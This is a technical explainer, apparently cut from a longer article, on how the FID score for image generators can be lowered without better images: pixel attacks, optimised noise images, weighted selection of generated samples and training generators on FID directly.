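Judging by a rough estimate from the percentages, the altered copies probably still scored worse than real photographs would have, despite the large drop. Berthet and colleagues separately report the first term of the score, the squared distance between the means, which fell to 2.6% of its starting value. For a typical starting photograph, that leaves about 0.026 Tr(Σ). For a random sample of 4,096 real images compared with 50,000 others, the term would be about Tr(Σ)/4,096 + Tr(Σ)/50,000, or 0.00026 Tr(Σ), which is a hundred times smaller.

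Berthet and colleagues did not try the attack on the output of an image generator. Going by the algebra, it should work there too, and with smaller changes. A generator's images already vary, so the attacker doesn't need the two-point targets and can shift and stretch the existing features until their mean and covariance match. The smallest change that does this moves the features by an average squared distance equal to the FID, as in the earlier two-image example, where both were 5. For a generator with an FID of 2, that distance is only 2, far less than the 2 Tr(Σ) that separates copies of a typical photograph from their targets. The two-thirds rule also holds here, so getting every image two thirds of the way would lower the score from 2 to about 0.22.

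This inference from the formula assumes that pixel optimisation stays accurate over such short distances. A random error with an average squared length of 2 would be small for the repeated photograph, but here it would be as large as the whole correction. Only an experiment could show whether the optimisation is that precise.

### Why the score stopped short of zero

Even if every copy had hit its target, standard software would not have reported an FID of zero, because it counts every image equally and the two-point construction needs the eigenvalue weights. Berthet and colleagues don't say whether they used the weights to compute the 11.2%.

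The choice matters a good deal. Equal weights give every direction the average eigenvalue as its variance, so for a typical starting photograph the share of the starting FID left over after perfect hits would be

1 − (average of √λᵢ) / √(average of λᵢ)

Suppose a quarter of the eigenvalues are 9 and the rest are 1. The square root of the average eigenvalue is √3, or 1.732, and the average of the square roots is 1.5. The share left over is 1 − 1.5/1.732, or 13.4%, which is more than the published 11.2%. More uneven eigenvalues would leave a larger share. If Inception's eigenvalues are at least this uneven, the published figure is weak evidence that Berthet and colleagues did apply the weights. It is weak because copies that missed their targets could have had a different pattern of variances.

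Weights cannot be the whole explanation, because they don't affect the mean. The two targets in each pair lie on opposite sides of μ and count equally under either scheme, so the error in the mean would have fallen to zero if every copy had reached its target exactly. It fell only to 2.6%, so some copies must have missed their targets.

Most of the remaining error was in the covariance. For a typical photograph, the starting score divides equally between the mean term and the covariance term. If the mean term fell to 2.6% and the total to 11.2%, the covariance term must have fallen only to about 20%. Still, the copies had gained a lot of variance from nothing. Berthet and colleagues also report FID averaged over random one-dimensional projections, which fell to 4.2%, and for the same typical photograph this is possible only if the copies' features had at least 58% of the total variance of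 the real ones. (Both estimates assume that the same reference statistics lie behind all the percentages.)

One likely reason for the misses is that some targets were negative and therefore impossible to reach, though this too is an inference, since Berthet and colleagues don't discuss it. Inception's features are never negative because its last pooling layer averages the output of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *TREND* (2021), which proposes a different way of modelling these features, reports an average kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) of 28.6 per feature on ImageNet, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Tails that heavy fit the case described earlier, in which a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large, and some of its targets must be negative.

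If an eigenvector weights all 2,048 features equally, its two targets put every feature one typical standard deviation (the root-mean-square over all features) above or below that feature's mean. If it weights mainly a few features, those features deviate further.

If a target is impossible to reach, some FID remains even after a perfect optimisation. For example, a single feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has the targets −1 and 3, but the closest an image can get to −1 is 0. A set with the values 0 and 3 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its FID is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the repeated image had started with a feature value of 3, the starting FID would have been 2² + 2² = 8, and about 6% of it would remain. Replacing −1 with 0 also raises the mean, and the 2.6% indicates an error in the mean.

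Other possible causes are that the search ran out of time or that the network cannot produce certain combinations of features, even when none is negative. The paper does not report the final loss, the number of steps or a curve of FID against running time, which would help to separate these explanations.

Some of this attack's targets are impossible to reach, but that doesn't protect FID, because achievable targets can have the same mean and covariance. For example, a feature that is 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2 also has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and it is never negative. More simply, an attacker can use the features of the real reference images as targets. Each of these is produced by an actual image, and together they have the right mean and covariance when every image counts equally, which also removes the problem with the weights. Alfarra and colleagues used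 such targets in a second attack, which started from random noise instead of a photograph.

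## Noise images that score as well as photographs

Berthet and colleagues wanted their altered copies to look unchanged. Two other experiments had no such requirement. Both started from random noise and produced images that still look like noise but have FID scores close to or better than those of real photographs. In 2022, Alfarra and colleagues matched the features of each noise image to those of one real image. In August 2026, Chen matched only the mean and covariance of the features across a whole set of images.

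### Copying real images one at a time

For each real image x_r, Alfarra and colleagues started from a random image x and changed its pixels to minimise

‖ψ(x) − ψ(x_r)‖²

where ψ gives an image's features. They took 100 steps of gradient descent and put no limit on the pixel changes. As in the DeepMind attack, every image has its own target.

The noise images reached an FID of 1.05 on ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels, and 9.94 on CIFAR-10, at 32 × 32. The ImageNet score is lower than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation images, and about equal to the scores of the best generators they tested. But the comparison favors the noise images, because each one imitates a photograph in the set it is scored against, while the validation images are new photographs. The original photographs score zero against themselves, so the 1.05 comes entirely from errors in copying them.

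The individual copies could be much farther from their targets than that figure suggests, because FID is only a lower bound on the average squared distance between each copy and its target. Suppose the copies have random errors that add 1% to the variance in every direction. The average squared error is then 0.01 Tr(Σ), but FID rises by only about 0.000025 Tr(Σ), about 1/400 as much. Alfarra and colleagues describe the features as very similar to the originals but don't report the error for each image.

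Fewer pixels may again explain the worse result on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 1.5 pixel values per feature, compared with about 74 for ImageNet.

The later layers of a classifier discard much of the detail in an image, so many different pictures, including noise, can have nearly the same features as a photograph. *Mimic and Fool* (2019), a paper on attacking systems built on such features, cites earlier evidence of this from AlexNet, an older classifier. To reconstruct a recognisable photograph from AlexNet's later layers, researchers had to add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The FID attack has no such penalty to remove the noise.

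One version of the attack in *Mimic and Fool* starts from an ordinary picture and gives it the features of another, and the result looks very similar to the starting picture. The paper lists the 2,048 Inception features that FID uses among the attack's possible targets. Together with the experiments by Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that an attacker could copy features closely without making the pictures look like noise.

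### Why raising FID is easier than lowering it

In their reverse attack, Alfarra and colleagues raised the FID of the real ImageNet photographs from 0 to 7,929 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. The mid-sized generator that Dufour and colleagues trained had a mediocre FID of about 35 before they tuned its guidance, so by this measure the altered photographs were over 200 times as far from ImageNet as the generator's output.

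The square root of FID is a distance in feature space. Doubling the pixel limit from 0.005 to 0.01 multiplied this distance by 1.6 on ImageNet and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. The distance grew more slowly than the limit, which suggests that limits below 0.005 would still allow large shifts.

Alfarra and colleagues explain that the attack mainly increases the first term of FID, the distance between the means. Inception features cannot fall below zero but have no fixed upper limit, so the largest changes are probably increases, which raise the mean. If the features of different images moved in different directions, the changes could cancel out and leave the mean where it was.

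One large mismatch is enough to raise FID. If the average of a single feature shifts by 89, the score is at least 7,921, even when the other 2,047 averages and the whole covariance still match. To lower FID to zero, an attacker must match every average and about 2.1 million covariance entries. The attacker also has less room to lower the score than to raise it, because it cannot go below zero.

In an appendix, Alfarra and colleagues warn that designers of GANs could improve their scores by adding imperceptible changes to the generated images. Neither of their pixel experiments demonstrates this, because small changes made the score worse and the good scores came from noise images with no limit on how much they could be changed. A later result by Berthet and colleagues is better evidence for the warning, although it too involved copies of one picture rather than a generator's output.

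### Matching only the mean and covariance

Chen used gradient descent to change 512 noise images of 64 × 64 pixels jointly, without giving any image its own target, until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of 512 real ImageNet images. Chen then scored another 512 real images against the same reference set to get a baseline for real images, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10.

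| Experiment | Reference images | FID of noise images | FID of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues, features copied | ImageNet | 1.05 | 0 (the originals themselves) |
| Alfarra and colleagues, features copied | CIFAR-10 | 9.94 | 0 (the originals themselves) |
| Chen, moments matched | ImageNet | 24.7 | 58.6 (held-out images) |
| Chen, moments matched | CIFAR-10 | 31.1 | 76.0 (held-out images) |

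The noise images scored 42% of the real-real baseline on ImageNet and 41% on CIFAR-10. Chen describes them as visually unrecognisable.

KID did not separate the ImageNet noise from real photographs either. It was 0.0000086 for the held-out photographs and −0.000052 for the noise images. Lower is nominally better, so the noise scored slightly better, but both values are practically zero. As a rough comparison, recognisable pictures from the generator BigGAN had a KID of 0.0075 or more in another of Chen's tests, which used a different set-up.

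KID can be negative because of the way it corrects for sample size. The usual estimate subtracts the error expected between two independent samples, so the result for two real samples is close to zero and can be positive or negative. A set fitted to the reference has less error than the correction assumes, so the correction can subtract too much. Chen's two recoloured bimodal sets are consistent with this explanation, with KIDs of −0.00032 and −0.00034, while real images in the same tests gave 0.000095 and −0.000057.

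A clearly negative KID might therefore be a sign of fitting. But this check would not have detected the noise images, because their KID of −0.000052 is within the range measured for real photographs.

KID compares third-order moments as well as the mean and covariance. Chen's optimisation did not match the third-order moments, so KID could have distinguished the noise from the photographs. However, any remaining third-order difference was too small to detect with 512 images.

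### How noise can beat photographs

The noise images had the same advantage over held-out photographs as Chen's fitted feature vectors, because Chen matched the images to the same sample used as the reference set.

With only 512 images in each, two samples of real photographs differ greatly by chance. After subtracting their mean, 512 feature vectors can vary in at most 511 directions, so their covariance has zero variance in at least 1,537 of the 2,048 directions in feature space. A second sample of photographs varies in a different set of 511 directions. This mismatch accounts for much of the FID between the two samples, even though both come from the same population.

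Suppose photographs have two features and are equally likely to be at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reference set contains the first two and the held-out set the last two. Both sets have a mean of zero, but the first varies only along the first axis and the second only along the second axis. The FID between the two sets is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Two noise images with features at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would score 0 against this reference set, but they would have no advantage over the held-out photographs against a fresh reference set.

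Likewise, even a perfect match to Chen's reference set would score about 58.6, on average, against a new sample of 512 photographs.

Chen's match was far from perfect, since a set with exactly the reference mean and covariance would have scored zero instead of 24.7. The reference photographs are such a set, so the remaining error comes from the optimisation. This error could matter much more with larger sets, which Chen did not try. With 50,000 images the real-real baseline falls to about 1 or 2, so photographs would score far better than the noise if the optimisation still left an error of 24.7. The result is therefore solid evidence that noise can score better than photographs in a small evaluation, but weaker evidence that this method would work in a standard one.

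### Why 24.7 is not an ordinary FID

Chen's FID of 24.7 was computed from 512 images, while published scores usually use 50,000. A published score of 24.7 might indicate a mediocre generator, but the two aren't directly comparable because the error in FID depends on the number of images. In the sampling-bias study of seven ImageNet generators, Chen and colleagues found that the usual estimate was off by 0.63 on average with 50,000 images and by 3.59 with 10,000. With 512 images, even real photographs score 58.6.

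Correcting a small-sample score afterwards is difficult. The estimator that Chen and colleagues found most accurate at 50,000 images, with an average error of 0.08, was off by 101.6 at 10,000. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tried extrapolation on a medical version of FID that also has 2,048 features. Extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score. The score is close to linear in 1/N for large samples, but the slope was about three times as steep at the small sample sizes in that study.

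Extrapolation makes even less sense for Chen's noise images, because it assumes that the images are independent draws from a generator that could produce more. Chen's set is fixed at 512 images, which match the reference moments only as a complete set. Their score of 24.7 can be meaningfully compared with the baseline of 58.6 from the same experiment, but not with a published FID.

### What remains in the features

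The two attacks differ most in what another score could still detect. If both work perfectly, copying gives the noise images exactly the same feature vectors as the photographs, and moment matching gives them the same feature mean and covariance, though the individual vectors can be quite different.

The relation between the two is simple when the sets are the same size. Subtract the mean from every feature vector and write the results as the rows of a matrix, X for the photographs and Y for the noise images. The covariances are equal when YᵀY = XᵀX, and this happens exactly when

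Y = QX

for some orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects without changing lengths. Each row of Y is then a blend of the rows of X. In other words, each noise image's deviation from the mean is a weighted mixture of the photographs' deviations. If Q does nothing except reorder the rows, every noise image copies one photograph. Any other Q gives a set that matches the moments without copying all the individual features.

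Even with 512 images there are many such sets. After matching the mean and covariance, about 130,000 of the 1.05 million numbers in their features can still vary, though not every combination corresponds to an actual image.

Blending changes the shape of the distribution. If four photographs have the feature values −1, −1, 1 and 1 from the earlier example, a blended set can have −√2, 0, 0 and √2, which raises the average fourth power from 1 to 2. Perfect copies would still average 1. A score that depends on fourth powers can therefore distinguish the blended set from the photographs. Real features can differ in many more ways like this. On ZID, the test Chen proposes in the same paper, the noise images scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86.

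Changing the statistic doesn't help when noise images copy the features of photographs. Any score computed only from the features gives perfect copies the same result as the photographs. This includes KID, MIND and a classifier trained to separate real features from generated ones. *Mimic and Fool* calls its attack "task agnostic" for much the same reason, since every later part of a system receives the copied features as its input.

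Even a picture reconstructed from the features would resemble the wrong image. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the features of their altered photographs. The reconstructions resembled the photographs whose features the team had copied.

Imperfect copies differ from their targets, but often too little to detect easily. MIND averages squared transport costs over random directions and multiplies the average by three times the number of features. It therefore cannot exceed three times the average squared distance between each copy and its target, so close copying lowers both MIND and FID. A more sensitive test might still detect a small error that all the copies share. Alfarra and colleagues did not score their noise images with KID or any other comparison of whole distributions, so how detectable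 their copies were is unknown.

Checking for duplicates could also expose the noise images. If the attacker copied their features from the reference photographs, each noise image would nearly match one photograph in feature space, which would be suspicious in a generator's output. The attacker could avoid this by copying features from photographs outside the reference set. The score would then be close to the real-real baseline instead of zero, and the features would look like those of a fresh sample of real images.

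A defender who suspects copying therefore has to look at the images or change the feature network. When Alfarra and colleagues repeated their attack on a version of Inception trained to resist small perturbations, the ImageNet noise scored 340 instead of 1.05.

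## Lowering FID by choosing which generated images to keep

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) cut FID by up to 72% without altering any images. They generated more images than they needed with StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, and kept a set whose feature mean and covariance were close to those of the reference images. Inspecting the images one by one would not expose the selection, because each is an ordinary output of the generator.

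### Features one step from class scores

The attack relies on what Inception's last features represent. The classifier turns the features f of an image into one score per ImageNet class with a single affine step,

scores = Wf + b

where W is a fixed table of weights and b a fixed list of constants. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. No other layer comes in between, so the features must contain whatever separates the ImageNet classes and need not contain anything else.

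If the features of a set have mean μ and covariance Σ, the class scores have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. Two sets with an FID of zero therefore also have the same mean and covariance of class scores. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because there are only about half as many scores as features. But when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance from features and from class scores for many snapshots of StyleGAN2 in training, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated. They treat this correlation as a guide and warn that it may not hold for other GANs.

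The link to ImageNet classes is awkward for datasets unrelated to ImageNet. FFHQ, a standard collection of 70,000 face photographs, is one example because ImageNet has no class for faces or people. Inception still assigns each portrait a most likely class, typically an accessory such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these poorly fitting classes "fringe classes" and the features behind them "fringe features".

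### Which parts of an image affect FID

FID has no value for a single image, so a heatmap of one image takes some preparation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the mean and covariance for 49,999 generated images, added one more image and calculated how FID would respond to small changes in that image's features. Just before the last pooling layer, Inception holds 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 positions, one for each feature. If Aₖ is the map for feature k, the heatmap is

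α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈A₂₀₄₈

where αₖ is the average squared gradient of FID with respect to the entries of Aₖ. Pooling gives all 64 positions the same weight, so the gradient is the same everywhere within a map. The heatmap therefore shows where in the picture the features that matter most to FID are active.

On generated faces, the bright areas of the heatmaps are mostly outside the face, where the object named by Inception's top class would be. Averaging the heatmaps over 50,000 images gives the same result. Heatmaps for LSUN Cat photographs are much better centred on the animal because ImageNet has several cat classes. Some background objects, such as washbasins, are still highlighted.

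As a check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues divided each image into an important and an unimportant half of equal area and added noise to one half. FID rose more when the noise was in the important half. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, repeated the heatmaps and also found that the important regions in FFHQ were typically outside the face. In bedroom pictures, the heatmaps highlighted a single object.

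The heatmaps suggest that the number of bow ties and seat belts in a set of portraits could affect FID a good deal. They don't mean that a generator could produce ruined faces and keep a good score, because a heatmap describes small changes to an otherwise normal image.

### Matching the most likely classes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tested this by counting how many of 50,000 real images fell into each top class. They then generated images, keeping each one only if its class still had room, until the counts were identical. According to the first version of their paper, this took between 800,000 and 1.5 million images, depending on the dataset. For faces, which needed the fewest, they kept about one image in 16. The procedure changes only how common each class is, without regard to image quality within a class.

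FID fell by roughly 10% on all five datasets. To see whether the images had improved, the team scored the same selections with three other feature networks. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV was trained on images without class labels, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

| Dataset | FID, random → matched | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
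| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 → 4.70 | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% | −0.7% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 → 7.37 | −10.7% | −8.4% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 → 5.17 | −8.5% | −3.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 → 11.76 | −9.3% | −10.5% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 → 9.39 | −8.4% | −3.8% | −0.4% | −2.1% |

When FID fell, the distance in ResNet-50 features usually fell substantially too, though less than FID, while the SwAV and CLIP distances hardly changed. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how closely a network's training was tied to ImageNet classes.

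A later replication, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (Mengping Yang et al., 2023), supports the attack but complicates that explanation. Selecting generated faces by matching Inception classes lowered FID from 2.81 to 2.65, or 5.7%. The distances computed with ConvNeXt and RepVGG, which are also trained as classifiers, didn't fall. Classifier training alone therefore doesn't seem to make a network vulnerable to a selection based on Inception's classes.

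### Choosing images by weight

Ten per cent is too small a change for a viewer to confirm or rule out by eye, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues went on to minimise FID directly. They generated 250,000 candidates, five times as many as they needed, and gave candidate i a probability pᵢ of selection. The weighted mean and covariance of the candidates' features are

μ_g(p) = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

Σ_g(p) = p₁(f₁ − μ_g)(f₁ − μ_g)ᵀ + p₂(f₂ − μ_g)(f₂ − μ_g)ᵀ + …

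The attack looks for the probabilities that give the lowest FID when these two replace μ_g and Σ_g in the usual formula.

The procedure adjusts a number wᵢ for each image and sets pᵢ to e^(wᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms, which keeps every probability positive. All the wᵢ start at zero, so every candidate is equally likely at first. Gradient descent then runs for about 100,000 steps, which takes 48 hours on one graphics processor. The team drew 50,000 images at random with the resulting probabilities.

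In an example with one feature, the reference values 2 and 8 have mean 5 and variance 9. Four candidates with values 0, 4, 6 and 10 also have mean 5, but their variance is 13, so FID is about 0.37. If 0 and 10 each get probability 1/6 and 4 and 6 each get 1/3, the variance becomes (25 + 25)/6 + (1 + 1)/3 = 9 and FID falls to zero, even though the candidates themselves are unchanged.

With real features, the attack cannot normally reach zero, because 250,000 probabilities have to satisfy about 2.1 million conditions. It still removed most of the score on four of the five datasets:

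| Feature network | FFHQ | LSUN Cat | LSUN Car | LSUN Places | AFHQ-v2 Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | 5.30 → 1.78 (−66.4%) | 8.25 → 3.05 (−63.0%) | 5.65 → 2.11 (−62.7%) | 12.96 → 3.59 (−72.3%) | 10.25 → 5.92 (−42.2%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 → 3.85 (−37.0%) | 12.33 → 7.17 (−41.8%) | 8.79 → 5.88 (−33.1%) | 15.20 → 9.35 (−38.5%) | 13.71 → 11.38 (−17.1%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 → 1.24 (−12.7%) | 2.99 → 2.71 (−9.4%) | 2.39 → 2.15 (−10.0%) | 3.12 → 2.60 (−16.7%) | 2.78 → 2.62 (−5.8%) |
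| CLIP | 2.76 → 2.64 (−4.3%) | 8.94 → 7.98 (−10.7%) | 7.75 → 7.33 (−5.4%) | 16.35 → 14.54 (−11.1%) | 4.25 → 4.04 (−4.9%) |

The smaller gain on dogs may be due to the smaller pool. That dataset has only 4,678 real images, and the team used 25,000 candidates.

The final draw is with replacement, so an image can appear more than once. Even with equal probabilities, about 4,700 of the 50,000 draws would be repeats, and unequal probabilities produce more. FID does not directly penalize repeats, as Chen's test with near-copies showed.

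### How many classes it takes

Optimising the weights on class scores instead of features worked nearly as well, lowering the FID of faces to 2.22, compared with 1.78 for features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then used even less information. They marked each image's N most likely classes with a 1 and all others with a 0, then chose weights that matched the mean and covariance of these lists to those of the real images. The mean shows how often each class is in the top N, and the covariance shows which classes appear there together. With N = 1, this is approximately the same as the first test.

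FID, still computed on the usual features, dropped steeply as N grew. Ten classes were enough to reduce it substantially on faces, and with more classes it levelled off slightly above the 1.78 from direct optimisation. Matching the same number of classes from the middle of each image's ranking had much less effect. The CLIP distance barely changed throughout. So most of the attack's reduction in FID on faces can be achieved by matching a short list of classes per image, without their probabilities.

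### Could the selection be a real improvement?

A lower FID from selection might reflect a real improvement, because FID is supposed to measure variety as well as realism, and selection changes the mix of images. For example, if 10% of real portraits include a bow tie but only 6% of generated ones do, a selection with 10% is closer to the real photographs in that respect, even though no single portrait is better.

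Kynkäänniemi and colleagues would consider a real 60% reduction in FID a major breakthrough and expect it to be obvious to a viewer, but random samples from before and after the selection look much the same. They also compared the 10% of candidates with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. The two groups contain roughly the same proportions of realistic faces and faces with clear defects, so the attack does not work by throwing out bad images.

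The paper's other evidence is that the distance changed much less when computed with SwAV or CLIP features. To argue that CLIP features are sensitive to quality, it cites a comparison of two generators that differed visibly in quality and by about 40% in CLIP distance.

This evidence is convincing about the quality of individual images but less convincing about the mix. A small grid is not enough to judge the proportions of 50,000 images, and the team inspected the images itself. The CLIP distance also fell by about 11% for cats and places, and the SwAV distance by 17% for places, which may reflect small real gains. Optimising a score directly improves it more than it improves a held-out score, even when the underlying improvement is real, so the contrast between 66% and 4% does not measure how much of the gain is false. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may have improved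 "in some minor way".

The selected images also appear to match real photographs in more than the chance features of the reference sample. For StyleGAN2 on faces, the team measured an FID of 8.31 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Extrapolating a line in 1/N through the two scores, as Chong and Forsyth do, gives about 4.5. Sampling error therefore explains only about 0.75 of the 5.30, while the selection lowered the score by 3.52. Most of that drop probably reflects a true correction to the mean and covariance of the generator's features. But the correction mostly concerns things like the frequency of seat belts, so few people would say the generated faces improved by two-thirds, even though the FID fell by that much.

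### The perceptual null space

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that an operation exploits FID's "perceptual null space" when it changes FID without perceptibly changing the generated results. The term comes from linear algebra, where the null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it maps to zero, just as these operations produce no visible change.

FID's sensitivity to changes in the perceptual null space is a separate weakness from its insensitivity to higher moments. Chen's constructions can change the distribution of features a great deal without changing FID because FID uses only the features' mean and covariance, and this would be true with any feature network. In the perceptual null space, FID changes a great deal while the pictures look the same, because the features respond strongly to things that viewers hardly notice or care about.

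A score that compares all moments should therefore fix the first weakness but not the second. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by scoring their selections with KID and with a version of KID whose radial basis function kernel is sensitive to every moment, neither of which they had optimised. On faces, KID fell by 87.5% and the all-moment version by 88.1%, and across the five datasets both fell by between 86% and 96%. Selection probably lowers these scores too because the candidates are ordinary generated images with ordinary features, so correcting their proportions brings the whole distribution closer to the real one. An artificial set can match the mean and covariance and still have a distribution with the wrong shape. The pixel changes of Berthet and colleagues exploited both weaknesses, since the copies looked unchanged and their targets matched only the mean and covariance.

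### A generator that did it by accident

A generator might also reproduce fringe features without anyone intending it. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) trained GANs whose discriminator (the network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones) receives only the features of a frozen, pretrained network. They usually chose EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, and avoided Inception to avoid favouring their method on FID. Their method trained up to 40 times faster and set record-low FIDs on 22 datasets. Their main model uses the generator of FastGAN, a GAN designed for quick training.

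Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained this Projected FastGAN on faces and compared it with StyleGAN2 at a similar FID. The first version of their paper gives the scores:

| Model | FID | CLIP distance | Recall (variety, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected FastGAN | 4.71 | 4.87 | 0.42 |
| StyleGAN2 | 5.63 | 2.90 | 0.46 |

Projected FastGAN has the better FID, but its faces are visibly more distorted and its CLIP distance is 68% higher.

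Sauer and colleagues asked 28 people unfamiliar with the method to compare sheets of nine random images. Participants first saw real examples from the dataset, then ranked two sheets by fidelity (how closely the images resemble real ones) and by diversity. Each person judged three pairs of sheets per dataset, drawn from Projected GAN, plain FastGAN, StyleGAN2-ADA (a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data) and real photographs. On faces, StyleGAN2-ADA won 32% of the fidelity comparisons and 24% of the diversity comparisons, while Projected GAN won 5% and 12%. Yet Projected GAN had the better (lower) FID, at 3.39 compared with 7.32 for StyleGAN2-ADA.

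This study is small, with 84 comparisons per dataset, and its percentages are hard to interpret. If every pairing had appeared equally often, as Sauer and colleagues intended, no source could have won more than half of all comparisons, but real photographs won 61% for fidelity. The ordering on faces is probably correct, because the gap is large. The raters did not see the pair of models that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues matched on FID, so the two comparisons support each other but test different things.

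In a larger study, Mengping Yang and colleagues asked 100 people to choose between sets of faces from the two kinds of generator. The participants preferred StyleGAN2 by 55% to 45%, although its FID was slightly worse (3.66 against 3.39). Stein and colleagues caution that judgements of whole sets are hard to interpret, because a single revealing image can determine which set a person chooses.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' explanation for the discrepancy, leaked ImageNet features, is less certain. Sauer and colleagues also scored their face models in SwAV and CLIP features, and Projected GAN scored better than StyleGAN2-ADA in both, although the raters preferred StyleGAN2-ADA. On photographs of churches, they replaced an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the discriminator with a CLIP-trained one, and FID improved from 4.40 to 3.80. A low FID therefore doesn't require an ImageNet classifier in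 training. Comparing the class histograms of the two generators' faces would test the leak more directly.

Pretraining sometimes produces a real gain. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) added pretrained networks to the discriminator of StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on 1,000 images per dataset, and asked 50 people per dataset which of two corresponding images looked more realistic. They preferred the version with pretrained networks, which also had the better FID, in 53.8% of cases for faces, 60.5% for churches and 63.5% for cats.

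## Training image generators to minimise FID

Sauer and colleagues did not train Projected GAN on FID, so any FID advantage it had was accidental. Other researchers have trained generators to minimise FID directly. Every step of the FID calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can lower the score by adjusting a generator's weights, just as it can by adjusting pixels. Such training usually lowers FID greatly, but whether the images also improve depends on the generator and on how strongly it is optimised for FID.

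### Beaks and second heads

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, first had to make the score fast enough to compute at every training step. The slow part was the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. They used batches of 128 generated images, whose covariance matrix has rank at most 127, and showed that the trace of the square root can be computed from the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix. This cut the calculation from about 12 seconds to 0.23 seconds, saving 13 days over 100,000 steps.

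They then added FID to the ordinary loss of three older GANs. FID fell from 21.8 to 11.5 for SNGAN on CIFAR-10, from 15.7 to 11.0 for DCGAN on celebrity faces, and from 129.5 to 97.6 for SAGAN on ImageNet. They used different sets of photographs for training and scoring, so the gains did not come only from fitting the chance features of one reference sample.

All three GANs retained their discriminators, and two further tests suggest that these kept the images realistic while FID fell. Glow, which has no discriminator, produced unrealistic artefacts when trained on FID alongside its usual loss. SNGAN also began to produce artefacts when its discriminator was removed after 1,000 steps.

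A third test without a discriminator had a different result. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took a BigGAN already trained for 100,000 steps and continued training it on FID alone. All 64 images they tracked changed visibly, so the generator was not simply adding faint noise. In every repetition, a bird without a beak gained something like one and a dog without a head gained ears, eyes or a head, but some of the dogs ended up with two heads.

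Suppose one feature responds to heads and another to eyes. If the generated images have too few heads on average, the mean term of FID pushes the generator to draw more, and the covariance term pushes it to draw heads and eyes together as often as they occur together in photographs. Because the mean term compares only averages, a second head on one dog makes up for a missing head on another in that term.

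The set-up probably favoured visible changes. To keep training stable, the pair adjusted only the generator's first two layers, which mostly determine an image's broad layout and have little direct control over fine pixel patterns. They also used a fixed set of random inputs, which they note makes FID easier to fool because the changes need to work only for those inputs. They describe only two of the 64 images in detail. The experiment shows that training on FID can add missing parts to an image, but not how often it does.

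### Why one batch is too small

Each training step uses one batch of images, and Yang and colleagues used batches of 1,024. That is too few images to give a full-rank covariance matrix, so the missing variance raises the FID however good the generator is.

Small batches also favour generators with too little variety, as Chen's shrunken samples showed. Suppose real images have a single Gaussian feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each batch contains two generated images. A generator that matches the real distribution gets an average batch score of 0.90. One with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.53 gets a better score, 0.58, because its batch means tend to be closer to zero. Training on the batch score would therefore reduce the variety of the images. The effect weakens as batches get larger, but it is stronger with 2,048 features than with one.

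Yang and colleagues tested batch-only training on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million weights that turns noise into an ImageNet picture in a single pass. Its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used even smaller batches, of 128, but their GANs improved. Those GANs started with FIDs between 16 and 129, which probably left so much room for improvement that even a badly biased loss could help.

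### Statistics from many batches, gradients from one

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, FD-loss, uses many images for the statistics and only the current batch for the gradient. It fine-tunes a generator that has already been through ordinary training:

1. Compute the mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r of the real features once. The fine-tuning needs no real images after that.
2. Generate a large set of images, typically 50,000, with the unmodified generator and store their feature statistics.
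3. Generate a fresh batch of 1,024 images and extract their features.
4. Combine these features with the stored statistics to get μ_g and Σ_g.
5. Compute the Fréchet distance and divide it by its own current value, treated as a constant, so that the size of the gradient doesn't depend on the scale of the features.
6. Update the generator's weights with the gradient from the current batch, treating everything stored as constant. Then save the new statistics and return to step 3.

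Step 4 has two versions. One keeps a queue of the features of the last N images and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. The other stores no individual features, only running averages:

μ_g ← βμ_g + (1 − β)μ_batch

M_g ← βM_g + (1 − β)M_batch

Σ_g = M_g − μ_g μ_gᵀ

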